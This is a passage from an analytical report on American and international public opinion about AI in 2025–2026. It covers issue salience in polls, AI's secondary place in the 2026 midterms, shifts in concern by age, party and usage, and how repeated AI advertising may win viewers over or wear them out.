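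These answers are also people's own estimates, not a test of knowledge. When asked what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI, 8% of US adults mentioned robots or science fiction, including films such as "The Terminator".

### What people name without a prompt

While awareness almost doubled, very few Americans named AI when Gallup asked an open question about the most important problem facing the country. The table shows selected answers by month in 2026.

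| Answer | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High cost of living or inflation | 11% | 8% | 10% | 11% | 15% | 14% | 11% |
| Immigration | 10% | 20% | 14% | 11% | 8% | 9% | 12% |
| War in the Middle East | 1% | under 0.5% | 5% | 8% | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| Unemployment or jobs | 2% | 2% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| Gap between rich and poor | 2% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 1% | 3% | 2% |
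| Advancement of computers or technology | under 0.5% | under 0.5% | under 0.5% | 1% | under 0.5% | under 0.5% | under 0.5% |

In a sample of 1,200, "under 0.5%" means fewer than six people, and some of them may have been thinking of social media or surveillance. If one American in twenty named AI as the country's biggest problem, Gallup would expect about 60 such answers a month.

Responses to the question can change quickly when a new issue emerges. The share naming the war in the Middle East rose from almost nothing in February to 8% in April, after the United States began military action against Iran. The share naming immigration fell 9 points over the same two months. That fits Zhu's zero-sum account, though changes in immigration policy or enforcement could also have caused the drop.

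Few people name AI even when they can list several problems. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), a report on the public's priorities for the coming year, covers a December 2025 poll of 1,146 US adults by a centre that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC run together. Respondents could name up to five problems facing "the United States and the world today" that they wanted the government to work on. AI wasn't among the ten most common answers, the last of which was taxes, at 13%. Because people could give five answers and include problems outside the United States, a lack of space can't be the whole reason so few mention AI. The word "today" may still have discouraged answers about AI's future effects.

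The most encouraging evidence for people who expect AI to become a major issue is that it is gaining importance. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, a slide presentation from early 2026, reported that AI had gained more importance over the past year than any other issue. But AI started near the bottom and still ranked only 29th out of 39. Gallup's figures from January to July show no sign of the rise in people's unprompted answers.

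### Why a list gives a different answer

AI appears far more important to the public when pollsters ask about it directly than when people name issues themselves. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2026 survey of 3,554 US adults. When asked about various parts of the economy, 49% said they were very concerned about the role of AI, 5 points more than for people being unable to find work and 7 points fewer than for gas prices. When asked an open question about what candidates should discuss, only 2% named technology or AI.

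People can give both answers without contradicting themselves because they can be very concerned about several issues at once. When asked to choose only one, someone who worries a lot about AI but slightly more about rent will choose rent.

Mentioning AI in a survey question may also create some of the concern the question measures. In a Blue Rose survey from March 2026, 52% of respondents were concerned that they or a relative would lose their job in the next year. When the question specified losing it because of AI, 56% were concerned. Losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. The gap is small, but it suggests that the words "artificial intelligence" made a few people more worried.

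### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

AI was a secondary issue in the congressional elections of November 2026, even in polls that asked about it directly. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 US adults from October 8 to 12. The economy was among the most important issues in their vote for 85%, the cost of living for 84%, healthcare for 69%, the war with Iran for 64% and AI for 35%. A third of adults is still a large group, but AI was 29 points behind the war with Iran, although respondents could choose as many issues as they liked.

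Gallup polled registered voters between October 1 and 19. Their top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) listed the same top three, with 50% of registered voters calling the economy "extremely important" and 50% saying the same of healthcare. In Gallup's poll, 47% called the situation in Iran extremely important and 30% said the same of data-centre construction, according to EconoTimes.

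Opposition to data centres is an imperfect measure of attitudes toward AI, because a voter may object to the noise or the electricity bill but not to chatbots. Opposition is also much more common than treating the issue as a political priority. In *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, Jones (2026) found for Gallup in May that seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data centre in their area.

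The 30% and the 35% aren't directly comparable, because the polls asked about different subjects and used different thresholds for importance. Answers about the economy show how much the threshold matters. Half of registered voters called it "extremely important" in the poll Khatib described, but 84% called it "very important" in a Pew survey conducted from September 28 to October 4. In the Pew survey, even foreign policy, the lowest-ranked of the six issues highlighted in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026), was very important to 57% of registered voters.

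By election day, most voters considered other issues more important than AI. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported on November 3 that about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That left about three in ten for healthcare, immigration, the war and every other issue, including AI.

Senior congressional staff had expected this. When Punchbowl News' survey *The Canvass Capitol Hill* asked them which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms, 93% named inflation and the cost of living and 6% named AI or data centres, with almost no difference between the parties. Such expectations can be self-fulfilling, because if staffers advise candidates to talk about prices, candidates will say less about AI and campaign reporters will have less to report about it.

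AI also lacks the party conflict that keeps issues such as immigration in the news. Daniller and colleagues found that 51% of US adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. Some may reject both parties' positions, and others may not know them.

### How AI can hide inside other answers

Some people who care about AI may not say "AI" to a pollster. Suppose a father in Michigan has a daughter who trained as a translator and can't find work because agencies now use software. When Gallup calls, he says the biggest problem is "jobs", which Gallup counts under unemployment. His neighbour, who blames a new data centre for her electricity bill, says "the cost of living". Both are worried about effects of AI, but Gallup counts neither answer under technology.

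Sorting answers into categories can also hide mentions of AI. AP-NORC used software to code what people wrote, had a person check the codes, and then merged the codes into broader categories for its report. An answer such as "AI is taking our jobs" could reasonably go under either technology or employment.

Gallup's most obvious categories for concern about AI's economic effects can account for only a small share of respondents. In total, 3% to 8%, depending on the month, named unemployment, wages or the gap between rich and poor, and it is very unlikely that all of them had AI in mind. More concern about AI could be counted under the cost of living, which 8% to 15% named, or "the economy in general", which 9% to 15% named, but both were already common complaints before most people had heard of ChatGPT.

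Blue Rose argues that voters don't separate AI from the cost of living, and see "one unified threat" from a system rigged for the elite. Its surveys make this plausible. In December 2025, 61% of respondents said their lives had become less affordable over the year, and in March 2026, 72% were concerned that AI would drive down wages for people like them. However, these figures come from different surveys, and the AI question itself made the link to wages. Neither figure measures how many people who complain about prices are thinking of AI. Blue Rose also has a stake in the answer, because it tests political videos for how much they increase support for Democrats, and its presentation recommends a populist message on AI.

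Pollsters could settle much of this with a follow-up question. When someone names "jobs" or "prices" as a problem, the interviewer could ask what they think is causing it. Pollsters could then count how many people mention AI unprompted.

### Whether AI follows the issue-attention cycle

If AI has not yet become a leading issue, it may be on its way up, or its moment may have passed. The economist Anthony Downs offered a way to think about this in *Up and Down with Ecology*, a 1972 essay about environmental politics. Downs argued that public interest in many domestic problems goes through five stages:

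1. The problem exists and specialists worry about it, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms people, who are confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. They learn what a solution would cost, often including benefits they would have to give up.
4. They become discouraged, frightened or bored, and interest fades as another issue takes over.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, though laws and agencies created at the peak may survive.

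The arrival of ChatGPT looks like the dramatic event in stage two. The slowdown in awareness after 2025 looks a little like stage four, but Pew's question measures how much people have heard about AI, and people who have heard a lot rarely forget it. The figure could therefore level off while interest was still growing, and it would hardly fall if interest collapsed. Gallup's question could show a loss of interest, but only after a rise, and AI has not risen above 1% in Gallup's results in 2026.

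The optimism of stage two is also hard to find, since most US adults have little confidence in the government to regulate AI. Americans seem to have gone straight from discovering the problem to doubting that anyone will solve it.

Downs thought an issue was most likely to go through the cycle if only a minority suffered from it, if its causes benefited many people or a powerful few, and if it soon stopped being exciting. AI arguably meets the first two conditions at present but fits the third poorly, because companies keep releasing new products and advertising them whether or not journalists are interested. Downs expected concern about pollution to fade more slowly than most, partly because people could see it and could blame a small number of villains. Data centres at the edge of town may make AI similarly visible, and a handful of very large AI companies may be similarly easy to blame.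 For now, the cycle describes AI's first years reasonably well but gives little reason to think that a decline has begun.

### Familiar, but seldom a priority

As Americans have been exposed to AI, nearly all of them have become familiar with it, and voters now include it on the longer list of issues they call important when asked. But exposure hasn't made AI one of the problems they raise themselves. The kind of exposure is probably part of the reason. The stories in McCombs and Shaw's study were about matters that politicians were arguing over, whereas an advert for a chatbot presents AI as something to buy, and a passing mention in an article about a company's profits doesn't present it as something for Congress to deal with. A person could come across AI hundreds of times in these ways and become thoroughly familiar with it without being any more inclined to base a vote on it.

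How much attention voters give AI also depends on what else is happening. In 2026 they had a war, high fuel prices and a divisive president to think about, and they might have thought more about AI in a quieter year. But AI could become a prominent issue even in a busy one. Mentions of the Middle East rose from almost none to 8% in two months, and a serious AI accident, or a wave of layoffs that employers openly attributed to AI, could have a similar effect.

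## How opinion has moved as awareness and use have grown

Americans' overall opinion of AI worsened sharply between December 2022 and August 2023, and on the longest-running measure it has barely moved since. For that measure, Pew Research Center has asked US adults six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. In four of those surveys, Pew also asked how much people had heard about AI, so the two trends can be compared directly.

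### A jump, then a plateau

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Had heard "a lot" about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | no figure |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 26% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 33% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 40% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 48% (February) |

Between the second and third surveys, awareness rose by 7 points and the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14. By June 2025, that share was 50%. It would have been 80% if it had kept rising by 2 points for every point of awareness.

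Awareness and concern have a correlation of about 0.7 across the five surveys from 2022 to 2026, but this is weak evidence that they rise together, because it depends on the change over a single interval of less than eight months. Without the 2022 survey, the correlation is about −0.4, though four surveys are too few for that figure to mean much.

Concern jumped between Pew's December 2022 and August 2023 surveys and then levelled off, which suggests a one-time change. A steady climb alongside awareness would have suggested that each extra news story, advert or conversation made people slightly more worried. ChatGPT had been public for about two weeks at the time of the December survey. By August, OpenAI had released a much stronger model, GPT-4, well-known researchers had signed public warnings that AI might cause human extinction, and Hollywood writers had gone on strike partly over the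 use of AI. Many people had also tried a chatbot and changed their idea of what AI was. Pew's surveys can't separate these explanations.

The change in wording after 2021 does not explain the rise in concern, because concern rose by just 1 point between the 2021 and 2022 surveys. More than a third of adults have stayed in the middle category, so not everyone who might become concerned had done so by 2023.

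### Younger and older adults moved in opposite directions

The national figure has been flat since 2023, partly because changes in different age groups cancelled each other out. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* gives the share of each age group who were more concerned than excited about AI.

| Year | Ages 18–29 | Ages 30–49 | Ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|
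| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% |

All three groups became more concerned in 2023. Over the next three years, concern rose by 13 points among the youngest adults and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. These changes are too large to be sampling error, even for single age groups. Among people aged 65 and over, concern rose from 45% in 2022 to 61% in 2023, then fell to 56% by 2025.

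The amount people have heard about AI can't easily explain this reversal, because younger adults had heard more about it throughout the period. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that in June 2025, 60% of Americans under 35 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 38% of those aged 50 and over. The younger group was still less concerned at that point (47% against 54%). A year later, adults under 30 were more concerned than people in their fifties and early sixties.

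Worry about jobs is a more likely explanation. Pew Research Center found that the share of adults under 30 who think AI will lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, while the share among those 65 and over rose from 58% to 63%. A 23-year-old looking for a first office job has more to lose if employers stop hiring beginners than a 60-year-old who plans to retire in five years. But the survey didn't ask people why their feelings had changed, and the young may also be reacting to AI in their studies, their social media feeds or the creative work they admire.

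### What Americans expect AI to do

People are more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than on themselves. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues asked what impact people expected AI to have over the next 20 years. For society, 40% expected a negative impact, 16% a positive one, and 31% equal amounts of both. For themselves, 31% expected a negative impact and 23% a positive one, and nearly a fifth weren't sure.

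A University of Pennsylvania survey that began on the same day got almost the same result, although it asked about AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years rather than on society over twenty. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, from the university's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports that 42% of 1,330 US adult citizens expected the impact to be negative and 17% expected it to be positive.

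Opinion varies widely from one use of AI to another. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, of 13 areas covered in two surveys, people were optimistic on balance only about medical research, where 57% expected a positive impact and 16% a negative one. For education, 29% expected a positive impact and 40% a negative one. The balance was much worse for jobs (12% to 58%), children's safety online (11% to 61%) and privacy (6% to 69%). People asked a single question about AI therefore have to average several very different judgements, and their answer may depend on whether they have just read about a new cancer drug or had their data stolen.

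Most Americans also think that AI is moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults from late September, in which 64% held this view, a quarter said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Gottfried and colleagues had found 63% in February, and YouGov found 65% in a poll ending June 1, so this opinion changed little during 2026. People can hold it and still like AI. For example, a teacher can enjoy using a chatbot to plan lessons but want schools to have more time to adjust.

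### Trust and the political parties

Confidence in AI companies has stayed low. In both August 2024 and February 2026, 59% of US adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 8% had a great deal or quite a bit. As with concern, the overall figures stayed the same while the parties diverged. Gottfried and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the parties in 2024, but by 2026, 65% of Democrats lacked confidence in the companies, compared with 53% of Republicans.

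After the presidency changed hands, Democrats replaced Republicans as the party less confident in government regulation of AI. Similarly, in most of the 25 countries that Poushter and colleagues studied, supporters of the governing party were more likely to trust their country to regulate AI. Answers about trust in regulators therefore depend partly on who is in office, regardless of what people have heard about the technology.

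Republicans and Democrats converged in their concern about AI, then showed signs of splitting again. Republicans had been more concerned since 2021, but *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), an analysis of Pew data, put the two parties at 50% and 51%. In the YouGov poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. Four months later, Labow reported 76% and 54%, widening the gap from 5 points to 22. The two polls used different samples and wording, which may account for some of the change, but a 12-point drop among Republicans is hard to explain by those differences alone.

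Neither party has gained much from the public's unease. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could do a good job. Thirty-one percent approved of President Trump's handling of AI.

The wording of trust questions strongly affects the answers. When Poushter and colleagues asked Americans in March 2025 how much they trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, 47% expressed little or no trust. When Pew asked about confidence in the US government, 62% expressed little or none the summer before and 67% the winter after. Opinion probably didn't improve by 15 points and then worsen by 20. People may find it easier to say they trust their country than that they have confidence in its government.

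### Why some surveys find growing optimism

Other surveys seem to show a less worried public whose views are changing. The market-research firm Ipsos asks people in about 30 countries about products and services that use AI. *Public Opinion*, a chapter in an annual review from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reports that the share who agreed that these have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. Over the same period, the share who said such products make them nervous rose to 52%.

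Those two shares add up to 111%, so at least 11% of people agreed with both statements. Ipsos lets respondents express hope and worry separately, whereas Pew asks them to weigh one against the other. Someone who becomes both more hopeful and more nervous would push up two of Ipsos' figures and leave Pew's unchanged. People may also think of a translation app when Ipsos asks about products and services, but of layoffs and fake videos when Pew asks about AI in daily life.

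Countries that answer the same question have moved in opposite directions, which wording can't explain. People in many countries became more likely to see benefits from AI between 2022 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In Great Britain, the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026, and the share who were excited about AI fell by 8 points in the last year, to 29%. Ipsos' *The British reserve* suggests that AI may not have lived up to the hype. Only 35% of Britons said that it had profoundly changed their daily lives in the past three to five years.

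Question wording may also make US opinion look steadier than it is. Pew's measure of concern rose by only 2 points between June 2025 and June 2026. But Quinnipiac University's national poll asks whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, and the share answering "more harm" rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, to 55% (The Star, *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them*, 2026).

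Pew's middle option could account for much of the difference. Someone who was evenly torn in 2025 and now leans slightly towards thinking AI harmful might still tell Pew that they are equally concerned and excited, but will say "more harm" if Quinnipiac makes them choose. More than a third of adults are in Pew's middle category, so many could have shifted a little without affecting its trend. The plateau since 2023 is therefore solid evidence that few people have moved from the middle option to outright concern, but weaker evidence that nobody's opinion has got worse.

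The result is milder again when people can choose as many words as they like to describe their feelings. In YouGov (2026), a survey of 1,099 US adult citizens, the most common choices were "cautious" (54%), "concerned" (47%) and "skeptical" (38%).

### Use has grown without winning people over

Americans now use AI much more than they did when concern jumped. In February 2026, 49% of US adults said they use chatbots, up from 33% who had ever used one in August 2024. Between April and November 2025, the share who never used AI for personal activities fell from 51% to 38%, and the share who used it daily rose from 14% to 21%, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026).

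As use of AI has grown, opinion of it has held steady on Pew's measure and worsened on Quinnipiac's. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the decline in its headline. If using AI made people like it, opinion should have improved. Yet people who use AI a lot are considerably more positive than people who don't. The Annenberg Public Policy Center divided its summer 2026 sample by how often people had used AI in the past month, and asked what impact they expected it to have over the next ten years.

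| Expected impact | Never used AI | Used it a few times or less | Used it many times or almost daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the US: positive | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| On the US: negative | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| On education: positive | 14% | 23% | 44% |
| On education: negative | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| On jobs: negative | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| On privacy: negative | 68% | 69% | 69% |

The last two rows show that heavy users are much more hopeful than non-users about education but just as pessimistic about jobs and privacy. Their hope about education may come from having learned things from a chatbot themselves, but a good experience with a chatbot does little to settle concerns about jobs or privacy. This fits Pew's February survey, in which 61% of chatbot users said chatbots helped their productivity and only 9% said they hurt it. The insurance clerk in Ohio can be grateful for the hour her chatbot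 saves and still suspect that her employer will eventually need fewer clerks.

People who already like AI are more likely to try it, which researchers call selection, so the gap in opinion between users and non-users doesn't show that using AI improves people's opinion of it. Suppose that half of a town's 1,000 adults start out favourable to AI and half unfavourable. If 70% of the first group and 30% of the second take up a chatbot, the town will have 500 users, 350 of them favourable, and 500 non-users, 150 of them favourable. Polls will then show that 70% of users like AI and only 30% of non-users do, although nobody has changed their mind.

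Selection can also create a false trend. In the spring, 46% of non-users in Annenberg's survey expected AI to have a negative impact on the US, and by the summer 54% did. Among heavy users, the share fell from 34% to 29%. The groups had different members each time, so the wider gap may not mean that people's views polarised. The share of people who hadn't used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, perhaps because of the summer holidays. If some of the new non-users had tried AI and disliked it, they would have brought their low opinion into the group. With only 195 non-users in one sample and 253 in the other, chance could also explain the 8-point rise.

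Nearly everyone in the summer survey had also taken the spring one, so the centre could measure how individuals changed. Among the 1,241 people who answered both, the share who expected a negative impact fell by 1.4 points, too little to distinguish from no change, while opposition to new data centres near their homes rose by 12.5 points. Opinion on a concrete issue can shift quickly even while people's general view of AI barely changes. The same interviews could show whether people who started using AI between the surveys became more favourable, but the published results compare only the groups.

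The national trend can't show whether using AI improves people's opinion of it. Even if use caused the whole 25-point gap in negative expectations between non-users and heavy users, turning another 16% of adults from non-users into heavy users would lower the national figure by only 4 points. Bad news about jobs could easily offset that. So the lack of improvement rules out a dramatic effect of use on opinion but is compatible with a modest one.

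### The same exposure, different opinions

People who have heard a lot about AI are slightly more positive about it than people who have heard a little. Gottfried and colleagues found that 29% of the first group expected AI to affect them personally for the better, compared with 17% of the second. In both groups, 31% expected it to affect them for the worse. People who had heard a lot were half as likely to be unsure, at 12% against 24%. Awareness seems to go with having an opinion, and the additional opinions are mostly favourable or mixed.

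That average covers very different groups, however. The table uses the same February survey to compare how much these groups know about and use AI with how they expect it to affect them.

| Group of US adults | Use chatbots | Have heard a lot about AI | Expect a positive personal impact | Expect a negative personal impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 66% | 61% | 20% | 37% |
| Ages 65 and over | 23% | 36% | 17% | 28% |
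| Upper income | 66% | 60% | 34% | 24% |
| Lower income | 41% | 44% | 17% | 32% |
| Men | 50% | 55% | 29% | 27% |
| Women | 47% | 41% | 17% | 33% |

Adults under 30 and people with high incomes use chatbots at the same rate and have heard about the same amount about AI. Yet the young adults are more likely to expect AI to harm them than benefit them (37% to 20%), while the high earners are more likely to expect benefit than harm (34% to 24%), so exposure alone doesn't determine attitudes. A plausible reason for the difference is that well-paid professionals are more likely to own shares, manage other people and have a record that employers value, so they may see the same news about AI as an opportunity.

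In 2024 men were 11 points more likely than women to have used a chatbot. That gap has nearly closed, but almost twice as many women still expect AI to be bad for them as expect it to be good for them, while men are evenly split. Men use chatbots more often, with 27% doing so daily compared with 20% of women, but that difference is much smaller than the difference in outlook.

Asian Americans are the most favourable toward AI of the racial and ethnic groups in the survey. Seven in ten use chatbots, and 41% expect AI to affect them personally for the better, compared with 20% who expect a negative effect. Gottfried and colleagues found that the pattern held after they accounted for gender, age, income and education. The figures cover only English speakers and don't show whether use or optimism came first.

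### Do people who understand AI like it more?

Attitudes toward AI also vary with how well people understand it, which is different from having heard of it or used it. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, by Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel (Journal of Marketing, 2025), found that people who knew less about AI were generally more receptive to it. In four initial surveys, most people expected the opposite. The researchers then compared countries and ran six more studies, in which they tested what participants knew about AI and measured how willing they were to use it.

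Participants who knew less about AI tended to be more willing to use it, even though they saw it as less capable and less ethical and were more afraid of its effects on humanity. Tully, Longoni and Appel argue that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. When software writes a poem or offers comfort, these people feel awe, which makes them want to use it. Someone who knows that a chatbot works by predicting likely words is less impressed. The pattern weakened or reversed for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, such as analysing test results, which supports this explanation.

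In most cases, Tully and her colleagues measured the knowledge people already had, and people who know a lot about AI may also differ from others in age, job or general scepticism. The finding therefore doesn't show that taking a course on AI would put people off the technology.

Melbourne Business School's international study, *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, links AI literacy with more use, trust and acceptance. This appears to contradict the result from Tully, Longoni and Appel, but both could be correct because they measured literacy differently. Tully, Longoni and Appel gave people a test, whereas the Melbourne study relied on people's own reports of their training and skills. A person who uses a chatbot every day will probably say they are good with AI, whether or not they could explain how it works. Confidence would then rise with use even if actual knowledge made people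 less likely to use AI.

### Whether heavily exposed countries are more negative

Poushter and colleagues surveyed 25 countries in the first half of 2025. In many of them, high awareness of AI and high worry about it did not go together, although the United States ranked among the highest on both.

| Country | Have heard a lot about AI | More concerned than excited | Trust own country to regulate AI |
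|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 53% | 28% | 41% |
| France | 52% | 35% | 47% |
| Germany | 51% | 29% | 70% |
| United States | 47% | 50% | 44% |
| Greece | 34% | 47% | 22% |
| Brazil | 22% | 48% | 36% |
| South Korea | 21% | 16% | 55% |
| India | 14% | 19% | 89% |

Japanese and German adults have heard slightly more about AI than Americans, but they are far less worried. Brazilians have heard much less than Americans but are about as worried. Across all 25 countries, the correlation between awareness and concern is about 0.36, so awareness accounts for only about 13% of the differences in concern. With so few countries, that correlation could be due to chance.

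In many countries, the people who have heard the most about AI are the most enthusiastic about it. In South Korea, 39% of those who had heard a lot about AI were more excited than concerned, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. The age gap is extreme in Greece, where 68% of people under 35 had heard a lot, compared with 20% of those aged 50 and over. Of the younger group, 18% were mainly concerned, compared with 59% of the older group. Young Americans slightly resembled young Greeks in 2025 but have since moved in the opposite direction.

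The surveys disagree about which countries are most exposed because they measure different things and use different methods. In the Melbourne data, 80% of people in emerging economies intentionally use AI regularly, compared with 58% in advanced ones. In Pew's data, people in poorer countries have heard much less about AI, and the correlation between awareness and national income per person is 0.81. Pew interviewed Indians and Kenyans face to face, whereas international online surveys such as Ipsos' tend to reach richer, better-educated city dwellers in countries where many people lack internet access. Some of the enthusiasm these online surveys find in emerging economies may therefore be limited to that group.

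People in English-speaking countries are especially nervous about AI in the Ipsos data. In 2026, 62% of Britons said AI products made them nervous, compared with an average of 50% across 32 countries, and Ipsos places the US, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand in the same anxious group. These countries share a language and therefore much of their news, films and online argument, and this shared content might affect attitudes more than the amount of it does. But in Pew's data, Italians, Brazilians and Greeks are about as concerned as Americans, so English-language media can't be the whole explanation.

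Trust in regulation explains differences in concern between countries better than awareness does, at least statistically. Across Pew's 25 countries, the correlation between concern about AI and trust in one's own country to regulate it is about −0.5, so publics with more trust tend to worry less. Trust may reduce concern, concern may reduce trust, or people who are unhappy with their country may be more negative about both. There are clear exceptions. Trust is similar in Australia (65%) and Germany (70%), yet 49% of Australians are mainly concerned, compared with 29% of Germans. Most Japanese adults don't express trust in their country to regulate AI, yet Japanese adults are much less worried than Americans.

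## Whether repeated advertising wins people over or wears them out

Companies repeat their adverts partly because people tend to like what they already know. Psychologists have tested that tendency since the 1960s, mostly with words, shapes and faces, and have found that liking usually rises over the first few showings, then levels off or falls. It is harder to say whether more AI advertising would increase liking, because many viewers are already wary of AI and dozens of companies are promoting much the same thing at once.

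### How repetition changes liking

In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), the psychologist Robert Zajonc described showing American students Turkish-looking words that meant nothing to them. The students saw some words once or twice and others 5, 10 or 25 times, then guessed whether each word meant something good or bad. The more often they had seen a word, the better they expected its meaning to be. Differences between the words couldn't explain this result, because Zajonc rotated them so that a word one student saw 25 times was new to another. He got similar results with Chinese-like characters and with photographs of strangers.

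Each extra showing increased liking by less than the one before. Liking rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of showings, so going from 5 to 25 showings added about as much as going from 1 to 5.

Nobody was selling these students anything, and even 25 showings did not clearly put them off. In 1970 another psychologist, Daniel Berlyne, proposed that repetition makes something more pleasant as people learn to recognise it, but also more tedious. In his account, the effect of learning is stronger at first but fades when there is nothing left to learn, while the tedium keeps building, so repetition could eventually backfire. In Berlyne's experiments, simple pictures lost their appeal faster than complex ones, and people tired more of one picture shown repeatedly than of several pictures mixed together. Advertising researchers call this decline wearout.

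A formula with invented numbers shows how the two processes combine:

A(n) = 10(1 − e^(−0.5n)) − 0.5n

In this formula, n is the number of times a person has seen an advert, and A is how much their liking has changed since before the first showing. The first term is the gain from familiarity, which cannot exceed 10 points. The second is the loss from tedium, which is half a point per showing. Nobody has fitted this curve to AI adverts or any others.

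| Showings | Gain from familiarity | Loss from tedium | Net change in liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 10.0 | about 0 |
| 30 | 10.0 | 15.0 | −5.0 |

Liking peaks when the gain from one more showing equals the loss. That happens when 5e^(−0.5n) = 0.5, which gives n = 2 ln 10, or about 4.6 showings. After that, each showing lowers liking slightly, until it returns to its starting level near 20 showings. A company that surveyed its audience after ten showings would still find them favourable and might wrongly conclude that it should keep going.

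In real experiments, the peak comes later. In 1989 Robert Bornstein combined 208 experiments on mere exposure and found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking, so exposure accounted for about 7% of the differences in how much people liked things. Liking typically stopped rising after 10 to 20 showings. Susanne Schmidt and Martin Eisend pooled only advertising experiments in *Advertising Repetition* (2015) and found that attitudes were most favourable after about ten showings, while memory for the advert was still improving at the eighth.

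Matthew Montoya and colleagues re-examined the broader research in 2017, using 268 curves from 81 articles. Overall, they found the rise and fall that Berlyne's account predicts, though it was clearer for things people saw than for those they heard. The shape depended on the material, so ten showings is at best a rough guide for adverts.

Most of these results come from laboratories, where participants have little to do except watch. At home, people talk, cook and look at their phones during the breaks, so they may watch an advertisement only a few times when it is shown ten times. But laboratory studies seldom last for months, while an advertising campaign can run that long.

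### Why AI adverts may wear out sooner

Repetition may do little to win over people who dislike something from the start. In 1971 Daniel Perlman and Stuart Oskamp repeatedly showed students photographs of men in flattering, neutral or unflattering roles. Repetition made the flattering pictures considerably more likeable and the unflattering ones slightly less so. If AI adverts work the same way, repeating them could please enthusiasts while irritating the half of US adults who are more concerned than excited about AI.

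In the invented formula, a wary viewer might gain at most 2 points from familiarity instead of 10. Their liking would rise by 0.3 points after the first showing, gain nothing from the second, and fall below its starting point by the fourth. The same campaign could therefore be well short of its peak with one viewer and past it with another, so an average across the two would not describe either viewer's response.

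However, people who are wary of AI may still like some adverts for it. A viewer who distrusts chatbots, for example, may enjoy an advert in which a family uses an AI product to find its lost dog.

New companies face a further disadvantage. Margaret Campbell and Kevin Lane Keller found in 2003 that the same advert wore out faster under an unfamiliar brand name than under a familiar one. Google can probably repeat its adverts more safely than an unknown start-up can.

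All of this research counts showings of a single item, such as one word or one advert, but AI advertising repeats a theme across many companies. Suppose the insurance clerk in Ohio sees 40 adverts that mention AI over a football season, and five of those are the same Gemini advert. If her liking depends on the particular advert, five showings put her near the peak of the invented curve. But if it depends on how often she has heard companies talk about AI, she is at 40 showings, where the curve is far below zero.

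The standard experiments weren't designed to show which count matters. Berlyne found that mixed pictures were less tedious than a single repeated one, which suggests that variety helps, but his pictures didn't all make the same promise. Raymond Burke and Thomas Srull found in 1988 that adverts for competing brands made people worse at remembering any one of them, so a crowded category can also weaken the benefit of familiarity.

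Discussing the Super Bowl, Derek Rucker, a marketing professor at Northwestern University, told Marketing Brew (*About that AI Bowl*, 2026) that viewers who see too many adverts for a product category tire of it and feel they have "enough information about that category". He said several of the companies in the category usually lose out as a result.

### How viewers rated the AI adverts at the Super Bowl

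The Super Bowl, the final of the US professional football season, is useful here because nearly 118 million people watched the same adverts on February 8, 2026, and several firms measured the reaction. According to iSpot figures published by Marketing Brew, 15 of the 66 commercials either were for AI companies or, like one for Svedka vodka, were made with AI. EMARKETER's *AI services beat beer and auto brands in Super Bowl engagement* (2026), which counted only AI platforms, found seven among the advertisers, up from one (ChatGPT) a year earlier.

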